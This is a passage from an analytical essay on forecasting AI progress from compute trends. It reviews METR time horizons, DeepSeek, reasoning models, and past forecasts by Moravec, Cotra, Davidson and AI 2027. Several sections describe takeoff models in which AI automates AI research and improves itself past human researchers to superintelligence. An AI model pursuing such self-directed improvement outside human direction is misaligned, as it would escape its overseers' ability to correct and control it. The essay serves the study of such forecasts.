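Over the same years, growth in the computing power sold each quarter slowed from about sixfold a year in 2023 to about 2.5-fold. A forecaster who applied the proportional rule to world chip sales would have predicted the opposite of what happened.

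However, the rule is about a single developer's research compute, and the leading developers' computing power grew faster than the world total. Chips sold in 2023 also took time to install and use, so some of that year's surge went into later models. But these two points don't fully explain the gap. If horizon and compute grow at the same rate, a 7-fold yearly increase in the horizon requires a 7-fold yearly increase in compute, and OpenAI's computing power only about quadrupled in 2025. Something other than the amount of compute must have contributed, most likely reasoning models.

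The recent measurements are also poor. METR's tasks are now too easy for the best models, and METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. According to Understanding AI, METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, was 5 to 66 hours. METR (2026) reports that fixing one modelling mistake cut its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes illegitimate. As of October 2026, METR's table had no figures for the newest frontier models, so it can't show whether the fast trend has continued.

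### Could AI research speed itself up?

Whitfill and colleagues assume that experimental compute is the only important input to algorithmic progress. This assumption excludes the possibility that AI systems could do AI research so well that progress accelerates without more chips.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a forecasting model based on that possibility. The model starts from METR's trend and adjusts it for slower growth in compute and for AI's contribution to research. In the model, progress passes through three stages. In the first, AI automates all of a developer's coding. In the second, it matches the best human researcher in "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. In the third, AI improves itself without human researchers until it far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

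The fastest scenarios usually involve a "taste-only singularity", in which each doubling of ability takes less time than the last because of better research taste alone. This happens if research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. With one of the modellers' preferred settings, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence within a year in 26% of simulations, and within three years in 43%. The modellers acknowledge that many of the settings are guesses.

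Compute matters even in this model. In a 2026 analysis, a modified version of the model simulated a developer that loses 90% of its research compute during such an acceleration. Progress became about six times slower in the median case, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times.

A simplified calculation shows where such a number comes from. Suppose the cut reduces research effort only fourfold, because AI and human researchers can partly make up for fewer experiments. Suppose also that progress becomes 6.3 times slower. The developer then trains for 6.3 times as long at a tenth of the speed, so it has 63% as much training compute when it reaches a given ability. To compensate, its methods must be 1.6 times better. If that makes the next improvement 1.6 times harder to find, the total slowdown is 4 × 1.6, or about 6.3, which matches the starting assumption.

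Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They estimate that the feedback would sustain itself only if each extra ECI point raised research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, or 9% more productive for each of those 16 points. The feedback was therefore too weak, even using a self-reported figure that Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. They also think the feedback is getting stronger.

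### Evidence from TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of research taste directly, using eight machine learning problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. The AI under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI, the same one in every test, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on one H100. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, and the best human attempt on each problem served as the standard.

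The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the expert needed 20 hours of computing to reach a score and an AI needs 10, the AI's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest, at 2.3, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that.

A doubling every three months is 16-fold growth a year, far faster than any developer can add chips. Suppose AI directed all of a developer's experiments, and the multiplier kept growing at this rate and counted as extra experimental compute in Whitfill and colleagues' formula. If actual compute doubled each year, algorithmic progress would eventually reach about 27-fold a year, instead of 1.9-fold. The proportional link between chips and ability would then be of little use.

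When Jaffe and Sherburn put their result into the AI Futures Model, the chance of a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these figures naive extrapolations. They also applied their result to the model of Cunningham and colleagues. In a fully automated laboratory, progress would sustain itself under most of the plausible settings. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress would not sustain itself once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. Developers have probably been in that position, since an earlier estimate put salaries at about a third of the cost of developing models, and experiments use a large share of research compute.

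Several of TasteVal's other findings point to slower progress. The quality of the AIs' final results, regardless of how much compute they used, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration. Recent models therefore reached an expert's score much sooner but did not improve on it at the same pace. Jaffe and Sherburn's classifier found no component new to the research literature in any of 540 final submissions. When they hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the multiplier of the two models they tested fell by about half, though with so few problems the drop wasn't statistically significant.

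The AIs also had disadvantages. For example, an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert, so a larger budget could improve its results. TasteVal is good evidence that AI can save compute on small, clearly defined experiments. It is much weaker evidence about research on the largest models, where a good measure of success may not exist and each experiment can take thousands of chips.

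### The compute-bottleneck reply

Some people doubt that software progress can accelerate without more chips, because ideas still need testing. If researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments to finish, even instant coding makes them only twice as fast. More AI researchers would generate more ideas, but they would have to share the same chips to test those ideas.

Better research taste partly overcomes this objection because it gets more out of each experiment. The finding that many gains appear only at large scale is harder to answer. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which ability equals the smaller of A (the level of methods) and C (training compute), multiplied by C. Once A is larger than C, better methods don't increase ability until C catches up. A promising method may also look useless in a small experiment, so a developer might need large runs to discover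 that it works.

Josephson discusses a counterargument from Tom Davidson, who models AI takeoff, that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though few developers can afford runs at the largest scale. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, which would have made it very large a few years ago. On this account, progress has continued partly because small experiments have used more and more computing power.

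Nobody has good data on how well researchers and compute can replace each other. Cunningham and colleagues call the main attempt to estimate this inconclusive. The proportional rule seems a reasonable default for the next year or two, while people still direct most research. A forecast to 2030 should also give substantial probability to faster progress than chip supply implies, especially on tasks with clear success criteria. Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress could accelerate on these "narrow" tasks, including parts of AI development, well before it does on most other work.

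### DeepSeek and the market fall of January 2025

The Chinese company DeepSeek provided a real-world test of what happens when training becomes cheaper. Josephson reports that the final training run of its V3 model took 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had taken 30.8 million GPU-hours on H100s, 11 times as many. At $2 per GPU-hour, V3's final run cost about $5.6 million, excluding experiments, staff and earlier models.

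DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and a reasoning model based on it, R1, the next month. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, reducing the company's market value by almost $600 billion. Many investors feared that developers would need far fewer chips.

An 11-fold saving equals more than two years of algorithmic progress at 3 times a year, but V3 came out only five months after Llama 3.1. Much of the difference came from design choices that Meta hadn't made. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a small part of its parameters for each token, while Llama uses all of them. DeepSeek also did some of V3's training with less precise numbers, which saves chip-hours but not FLOP. Comparing chip-hours therefore makes progress in methods look larger than it was. Josephson notes that DeepSeek's most important innovations work best at large scale.

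Demand for chips kept growing. Nvidia's revenue rose 65% in the fiscal year that began on the day its shares fell. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued that companies put the savings from better methods into training smarter models, because a more capable model is worth so much. The sales figures fit that explanation, though they don't show how much Nvidia would have sold without DeepSeek.

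A result like DeepSeek's gives forecasters a reason to raise their estimates of the effective compute from a given number of chips, but it doesn't by itself justify lowering their estimates of chip sales. It also makes a developer's chip count less informative about that developer's ability, since a company with fewer chips may have better methods.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024, write out a long series of steps before they answer. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens the approaches that lead to correct answers. Gundlach and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that reasoning improves models about as much as 10 times more pretraining compute would.

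A forecast based only on pretraining would have missed that gain. Reasoning models still depend on chips, but they use more of them when answering questions. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, while the cost of running the best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, about half of the improvement over time was associated with higher spending on answers.

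Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested what models can do without writing out any steps. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from 2026, succeeded half the time on questions that take people about three minutes. This horizon had doubled roughly every year since 2019, growing about 130-fold in seven years, compared with about 8,000-fold at METR's overall rate. The tasks differ, but the gap suggests that much of the growth in time horizons came from models using computation at answer time. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that a newer OpenAI model is much better at problems that require several steps in a row, even without writing them down, so the slower trend may have changed too.

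Some of the gain from reinforcement learning may have been temporary. If its share of a developer's training compute rises from 1% to 50% in two years while total training compute grows 5-fold a year, the compute for reinforcement learning grows about 35-fold a year. Once the share stops rising, that growth drops to 5-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's update, predicts that horizon growth will slow in 2026 or 2027 for this reason. If so, the trend since 2023 is a poor basis for a forecast to 2030.

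### Models the public can't use

Developers have used their chips to train stronger models than the ones they have released. METR publishes a model's time horizon only after the model becomes public. If the horizon doubles every 129 days and a developer holds a model back for six months, its best internal model has a horizon about 2.7 times as long as that of its best public model.

A constant delay wouldn't affect the measured growth rate. But if safety concerns lengthened the delay, public progress would appear to slow even if internal progress didn't, and a forecaster could wrongly attribute the slowdown to a shortage of compute. The delay would also matter for any forecast of automated AI research, because developers can use their strongest models for that work before anyone outside has tested them.

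## How past hardware-based forecasts turned out

Since the 1970s, forecasters have used hardware trends to predict when human-level AI will arrive. Enough time has passed for later data to show which of their inputs were wrong. Most of the predicted dates still can't be judged, because they are in the future or because people disagree about what counts as human-level AI.

### Moravec's $1,000 brain

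In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the robotics researcher Hans Moravec predicted that a computer powerful enough to match the brain would cost about $1,000 sometime in the 2020s. He began with the retina because robot vision programs did a similar job. The retina makes about a million detections of edges and movement, ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times larger, so matching it takes 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

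He then extended the trend in computing per dollar, which had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. AI programs in 1998 typically had 500 million instructions a second available, so they needed 200,000 times more computing power, or 17.6 doublings. That would take until about 2016 at the fastest rate, 2024 at the middle one and 2033 at the slowest.

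The hardware Moravec forecast arrived roughly on time. At 2025 prices, an H100 does about 7.6 × 10¹³ 8-bit operations a second per $1,000, and a GB300 does about 1.2 × 10¹⁴. But matrix arithmetic on short numbers is less versatile than the instructions Moravec was counting. The H100's ordinary 32-bit circuits provide only about a fortieth of his target per $1,000.

Moravec's larger mistake was to think that nobody would devote a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to imitating one person when people were so cheap. He therefore expected AI research to wait for affordable hardware. Yet xAI spent an estimated $490 million training Grok 4. Moravec had already explained why such spending could make sense, since a large computer can train a program once and millions of cheaper machines can then run copies of it. He guessed that the training computer might be 1,000 times as powerful as the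 one in a robot. Grok 4's training took the equivalent of 114,000 H100s for 90 days.

The economist Robin Hanson identified the weak point in Moravec's argument in comments published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998). He asked whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or on the largest one available to any researcher. If it was the typical one, he wrote, the field could speed up by firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. AlexNet, which needed only two gaming cards, fits Moravec's view that AI was waiting for cheap hardware. Progress since then better fits the view that the largest available computers matter most.

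Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, lists how his own estimates had changed.

| Time of estimate | Operations per second needed | Type of computer | Expected arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s | 10¹² | A project on the scale of Apollo | In about 10 years |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer | In about 20 years |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

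His estimate of the required computing power rose 100-fold as he changed his method, which adds about ten years to the forecast if computing power doubles every 18 months. His view of who would pay changed the forecast date much more. As late as 1978, in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he argued that the millionfold gap between computers and nervous systems could close in ten years.

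### The 3.4-month doubling

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. OpenAI advised that, as long as the trend continued, people should prepare for systems far more capable than those of the day. This was more a conditional warning than a forecast, but it encouraged readers to extrapolate the trend.

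Training AlexNet took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so growth of 300,000 times puts AlphaGo Zero, the largest run in the data, at about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP in late 2017. Doubling every 3.4 months from there gives 2.4 × 10³¹ FLOP by mid-2025, roughly 50,000 times the approximately 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Grok 4 took. Even the 5.7-month doubling time that Sevilla and colleagues later found would have given a figure 23 times too high from the same starting point, because AlphaGo Zero was far above the trend and the extrapolation carries that lead into every later year.

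The trend failed because spending couldn't grow fast enough. AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends*, which Ryan Carey wrote two months after OpenAI's post, noted that the computing used in the largest experiments was growing about tenfold a year, while the cost of computing fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest experiments therefore had to rise between 5.6-fold and 8.2-fold a year. Starting from roughly $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, it would have passed $100 billion in four to five years.

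By 2021, training runs had clearly fallen behind the trend in OpenAI's post *AI and Compute*. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, by Lyzhov, calculated that keeping up would have required a run about 100 times as large as GPT-3's, at a cost of $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. Lohn and Musser's policy paper, also titled *AI and Compute*, concluded that the growth rate was unsustainable and that a slowdown might already have begun. They were right that the 3.4-month doubling could not last, but the pause was short. The training compute of leading language models has since grown about fivefold a year, so a forecast based on the flat years would have been far too low.

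### How Bio Anchors worked

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote a report that became known as Bio Anchors. Bio Anchors estimates when a developer will be able to afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning roughly AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It does this by comparing the compute such a model would need with the compute a developer could buy.

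Moravec had estimated only the computing power needed to run a mind. Cotra also estimated what it would take to train one. In simplified form, her main calculation was:

training compute = FLOP/s to run the model × seconds per training example × number of examples

The length of an example matters because feedback on some skills is slow. A model can learn within a second whether it guessed the next word correctly, but it might have to work for a year to learn whether a business plan was good. The table shows the effect of this length, using Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations a second and, for illustration, 10¹³ examples.

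| Length of one example | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 10²⁷ |
| 1 hour | 3.6 × 10³⁰ |
| 1 year | 3.2 × 10³⁴ |

Nobody knew which length was right, so Cotra used several. She added other "anchors" from biology, including the computation that all animals' nervous systems had done during evolution. She weighted the anchors and combined them into a probability distribution for the compute needed with 2020 methods.

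To estimate how much computing a developer could afford each year, she projected how much it would spend on one training run, how much computing a dollar would buy, and how far better methods would reduce the requirement. The model's probability of transformative AI by a given year is the chance that the computing a developer can afford by then is enough. Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance that 10²⁹ FLOP is enough with 2020 methods and a 50% chance that 10³⁵ is enough. The probability then reaches 20% in the year when a developer can afford the equivalent of 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods, and 50% in the year when it can afford the equivalent of 10³⁵.

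The median came out at about 2050. Cotra moved her own median to 2040 two years later.

### Which inputs were wrong

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who had reviewed the original report, compared these inputs with later estimates from Epoch AI. He found that Cotra had forecast the growth of spending and the fall in computing costs fairly well but had left out the growing length of training runs. Her worst error was in algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30% a year, while a later estimate was 200%.

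Her spending forecasts look reasonable. She expected the most expensive run to cost about $20 million by the end of 2020 and $1 billion in 2025. GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million in 2020, and Grok 4 cost $490 million in 2025. She meant to include models that companies kept private, so her figures should be somewhat higher than those for public models. Other forecasters had more information and did much worse. In the summer of 2022, the typical participant in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament predicted that the most expensive run in 2024 would cost less than OpenAI spent on training GPT-4 in 2022.

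Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main input. Her main source was a 2020 study of image classifiers by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate for transformative AI. She reasoned that researchers can tune their methods to a narrow benchmark but not to a task that no AI can do yet, and that such a task might require progress on several separate problems.

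On a logarithmic scale, this adjustment from 68% to 30% accounts for about a third of the gap between her figure and 200%. The rest came from the evidence she used. According to Alexander, later research showed that progress looks much slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings, than at the frontier. Because the error compounds, five years of progress at 200% a year reduces the compute requirement 65 times as much as five years at 30%.

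The 200% figure isn't settled either. As the previous section described, Gundlach and colleagues could explain progress of only about 2.1-fold a year, and Whitfill's rough correction gives 13%. If the true rate is that low, Cotra was too optimistic about algorithms, and recent progress must have come from sources other than algorithms.

### Davidson's model and its update

Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model extended Bio Anchors with a feedback loop in which AI gradually automates research on chips and algorithms, speeding up both. The main new input is an "effective FLOP gap", the extra effective compute that separates an AI able to do 20% of economic tasks from one able to do all of them. Davidson's central estimate was a factor of 10,000. By Alexander's account, the change moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

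John Crox updated the model in 2025, and Alexander relied on his work, but they give different growth rates for effective compute. Alexander says Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year and it actually grew 10.7-fold. Crox says Davidson expected about 2.5-fold and the actual rate was about 12-fold.

The two higher figures assume that algorithms improve threefold a year. Crox multiplied that by fourfold growth in training compute, the low end of Epoch AI's range. Alexander used 3.6-fold for compute growth, calculated by multiplying the growth in spending, price-performance and run length. In Epoch AI's own breakdown of training compute, multiplying components this way also gave a lower figure than direct measurement.

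The lower figures differ more. Davidson's settings had the world economy growing 3% a year, the share of it spent on computing 19% and the fraction of that computing used for training 55%, which together make training spending grow 1.9-fold a year. Research effort grew 18% a year, which made algorithms about 23% better, and slowly improving chips brought total growth to about 2.5-fold. Cotra expected spending to grow faster at first, from $20 million to $1 billion in five years, or 2.2-fold a year. With chips improving 35% a year and algorithms 30%, the total is about 3.8. From 2025 she expected spending to double only every two years, which lowers the total to 2.5. The 3.6 is therefore plausible for Cotra's early years but too high for Davidson. Alexander's review also gives 3.6 as the actual growth of training compute alone, so the two are easy to confuse.

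The next table applies the rates to a gap of twelve orders of magnitude, the distance from GPT-3 that Alexander says Bio Anchors had to cover.

| Growth in effective compute per year | Time to grow 10¹²-fold | Date, starting in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 30 years | 2050 |
| 3.6 times | 22 years | 2042 |
| 10.7 times | 12 years | 2032 |
| 12 times | 11 years | 2031 |

When Crox changed only the growth rates in Davidson's model to Epoch AI's numbers, the date for full automation moved from 2040 to late 2034. Cutting the required compute from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, a factor of 5,000, moved it to 2032 on its own. The two changes together moved it to late 2028, or to about 2030 on average across his scenarios. Alexander therefore overstates the effect of Epoch AI's numbers alone when he writes that the model gives AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any intellectual work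 a person can) in 2030 once it has them.

The evidence for the cut in required compute is thin. Crox judged that AI systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of AI research tasks and estimated their effective compute at about 10²⁷ FLOP. He then used Davidson's assumption that going from 1% to 100% of tasks takes a millionfold increase in effective compute. He acknowledged that the 2.5% figure was hard to support with data.

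### Did anyone know the required compute?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, criticized Bio Anchors in 2021 for assuming we know how much intelligence a given amount of compute will produce. He argued that neither Moravec nor Cotra could know this. He said Cotra's numbers described one way of building AI, and the first method to succeed might have quite different requirements. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy quotes him at length in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*.

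If he is right, the corrected model's plausible date is weak evidence for the model. The model divides one uncertain quantity by another, so very different corrections can give nearly the same date. Growth of 10.7-fold a year with a requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP gives about 2032, and growth of 3.6-fold a year with a requirement of about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP gives 2030. Nobody can tell from the date whether the growth rate or the requirement was wrong. The date is also plausible only because it is close to what forecasters now believe, and some of them formed their views with models descended from Bio Anchors.

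Karnofsky replied that Cotra's estimate was meant as a soft upper bound, because if a brute-force method would work by a certain year, someone will probably have found that method or a more efficient one by then. Cotra's report made the same argument and allowed for entirely different kinds of AI. Yudkowsky answered that the brute-force method might never work, in which case the estimate would not be an upper bound. He mostly expected the GPT design to stall not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level GPT-4 would reach. Later models went well past that level, but reasoning training contributed a lot, so they are only a partial test of scaling up the old design.

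Alexander replies differently, arguing that the requirement matters less than it seems when effective compute grows this fast. At 10.7-fold growth a year, a 1,000-fold error in the requirement moves the date by less than three years. This is a good argument for errors of that size, but the illustrative requirements for one-second and one-year examples differ by a factor of 30 million. Growth at that rate would take more than seven years to cover the difference, or over 12 years if it slowed to fourfold a year.

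He also points out that the extreme anchors roughly cancel, so the most plausible one, in the middle, gives nearly the same date by itself. The extreme anchors therefore had little effect on the median, but the middle one could still be wrong.

Training runs so far provide a limited test of Cotra's numbers. The largest probably took between 10²⁷ and 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which exceeds the one-second figure in the illustration even before counting improvements in methods. Today's AI can do a great deal, but it hasn't automated the economy, so Cotra's lowest estimates of the computing required were probably too low. A very wide range of higher estimates remains possible.

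Critics also identified the model's weak inputs early. The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the forecast depended mostly on Moore's law continuing, and added in passing that the estimate of algorithmic progress was based on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn objected that Cotra had used single values rather than ranges for the rates of price decline and algorithmic progress. As a result, the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median. A range for algorithmic progress would have made it less confident and more useful.

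Newer models use other evidence to estimate how much compute is needed. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) estimates the effective compute needed to automate coding from how much AI already speeds up developers and from AI companies' revenue. Both measures relate more directly to automated coding than the brain does, but the method still has to extrapolate beyond them.

### The chip forecast in AI 2027

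AI 2027 is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within about three years. Its hardware supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025), projected that the world's stock of AI chips would grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. Dean got a growth rate of about 2.25-fold a year by multiplying a 1.35-fold gain in chip efficiency by 1.65-fold growth in production. He expected packaging and memory to limit production growth.

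The later figures below use Epoch AI's estimates that the stock tripled in 2025 and reached 16 million by the end of that year. The 2026 figures use the 2.6-fold annual growth in capacity that Epoch AI reported in November. All stocks are in millions of H100-equivalents.

| End of year | Dean's forecast | Growth | Later estimate | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.5 | | 5.3 | |
| 2025 | 18 | 2.1 times | 16 | 3.0 times |
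| 2026 | 40 | 2.2 times | 42 | 2.6 times |

The forecast for 2026 was within about 5%, but partly by luck. Dean's starting figure was too high and his growth rates were too low, and the two errors cancelled. If he had started from 5.3 million with the same growth rates, he would have predicted about 25 million for the end of 2026. The later figures are also uncertain, and the 2025 total could be as low as about 12 million.

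He underestimated spending. He projected that $600 billion would be spent on AI data centres in 2026, but Nvidia expects the five largest hyperscalers alone to invest nearly $800 billion, though some of that is for things other than AI. Computing power therefore seems to have cost more than he expected.

His figures for the leading developer were good too. He assumed that OpenAI had 460,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI later estimated 386,000. He also assumed that a leading company would average 1 million during 2025 and 4 million during 2026. OpenAI ended 2025 with about 1.7 million, and Epoch AI expects leading developers' capacity to grow about fourfold in 2026. Dean projected that the leading developer would use 10 gigawatts of power by the end of 2027, and OpenAI's internal forecast is in the low double digits.

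Training runs were smaller than Dean expected. He projected a run of 10²⁷ FLOP by May 2025, but Grok 3, the largest known run at that point, used less than half of that, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used less still. He had assumed that OpenAI used 40% of its computing power for training runs in 2024 and 4% for experiments. Epoch AI's *OpenAI compute spend* estimates that final runs of released models took about 7% of the company's compute spending. So a forecast of total chip supply can be accurate even when the training-run forecast based on it is much too high.

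The scenario as a whole has also run ahead of events. In February 2026, AI Futures Project graded its own predictions in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* and found that events were moving at 58% to 66% of the predicted pace. The chip forecast did better because suppliers had already planned most of the capacity for the next two years. Later years are harder to forecast. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which builds on Dean's work, forecasts that growth will slow to about 1.25-fold a year by 2031 because of shortages of the lithography machines that print chips.

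### How fast errors grow

Dean was forecasting less than three years ahead and Cotra about thirty. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how much difference that should make. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the cost changes by an average amount, the drift, plus a random shock that becomes permanent. A forecaster estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes and extends it t years. The variance of the error in the logarithm is then

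K² × (t + t²/m)

where K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. The t comes from new shocks, which accumulate over time. The t²/m comes from misjudging the drift, because a small error in the slope grows with every year of projection. When t equals m, the two contribute equally.

With K = 0.2, m = 15 and t = 5, the variance is 0.04 × (5 + 25/15) = 0.267. The standard deviation is 0.516, and e^0.516 is about 1.7, so the true cost has roughly a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of 1.7 of the forecast.

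Farmer and Lafond tested the method on 53 technologies by making more than 6,000 forecasts from past data. Errors grew about as the formula predicts as the forecasts reached further ahead, but squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, mainly because one year's shock tends to resemble the previous year's. The table shows one standard deviation with and without doubling the squared error.

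| Years ahead | Simple formula | Squared errors doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 5 | 1.7 times | 2.1 times |
| 10 | 2.3 times | 3.2 times |
| 30 | 6.7 times | 15 times |

Computer hardware is noisier than the example. Farmer and Lafond estimate K at 0.24 for transistors and 0.38 for memory chips, and at 0.38 the simple five-year factor is 2.7. They also found that longer histories gave better forecasts, up to 16 years, the longest they could test widely. Adding a second method may not help much, because *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts from time trends and forecasts from cumulative production usually missed in the same direction by similar amounts.

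The formula has no term for a break in the trend. The 53 technologies included some breaks, so the doubled errors reflect breaks of ordinary size. But a 2010 forecast that extended the old trend in training compute for ten years would have been wrong by a factor of about 16,000, compared with the 2.3 or 3.2 in the table. Farmer and Lafond studied costs, and they warn that production seems more likely than costs to depart from steady exponential growth. The same is probably true of spending on AI, which depends on investors' decisions.

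The formula also assumes that forecasters measure the drift on the same technology they are forecasting, but Cotra measured algorithmic progress on image classifiers and applied it to transformative AI. The formula doesn't apply to the required compute, which is a single unknown number with no past trend to extend.

At growth of 10.7-fold a year, a 1.7-fold error in the chip price moves the forecast date by less than three months, while Crox's change to the required compute moves it by three and a half years. The last table compares the forecasts by input.

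| Input | Moravec | OpenAI | Cotra | Davidson | Dean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip price | About right | Not forecast | About right | About right | Somewhat too low |
| Spending | Far too low | Trend far too steep | Within a factor of about 2 for 2025 | Growth too slow | Too low for 2026 |
| Algorithmic progress | Not forecast | Not forecast | 30% a year, against a later estimate of 200% | About 23% a year, against 200% | Not needed for chip supply |
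| Required compute | Raised 100-fold between the 1970s and 1998, still unknown | Not forecast | Lowest values probably too low, the rest untested | Cut 5,000-fold in the 2025 update, still unknown | Not needed for chip supply |
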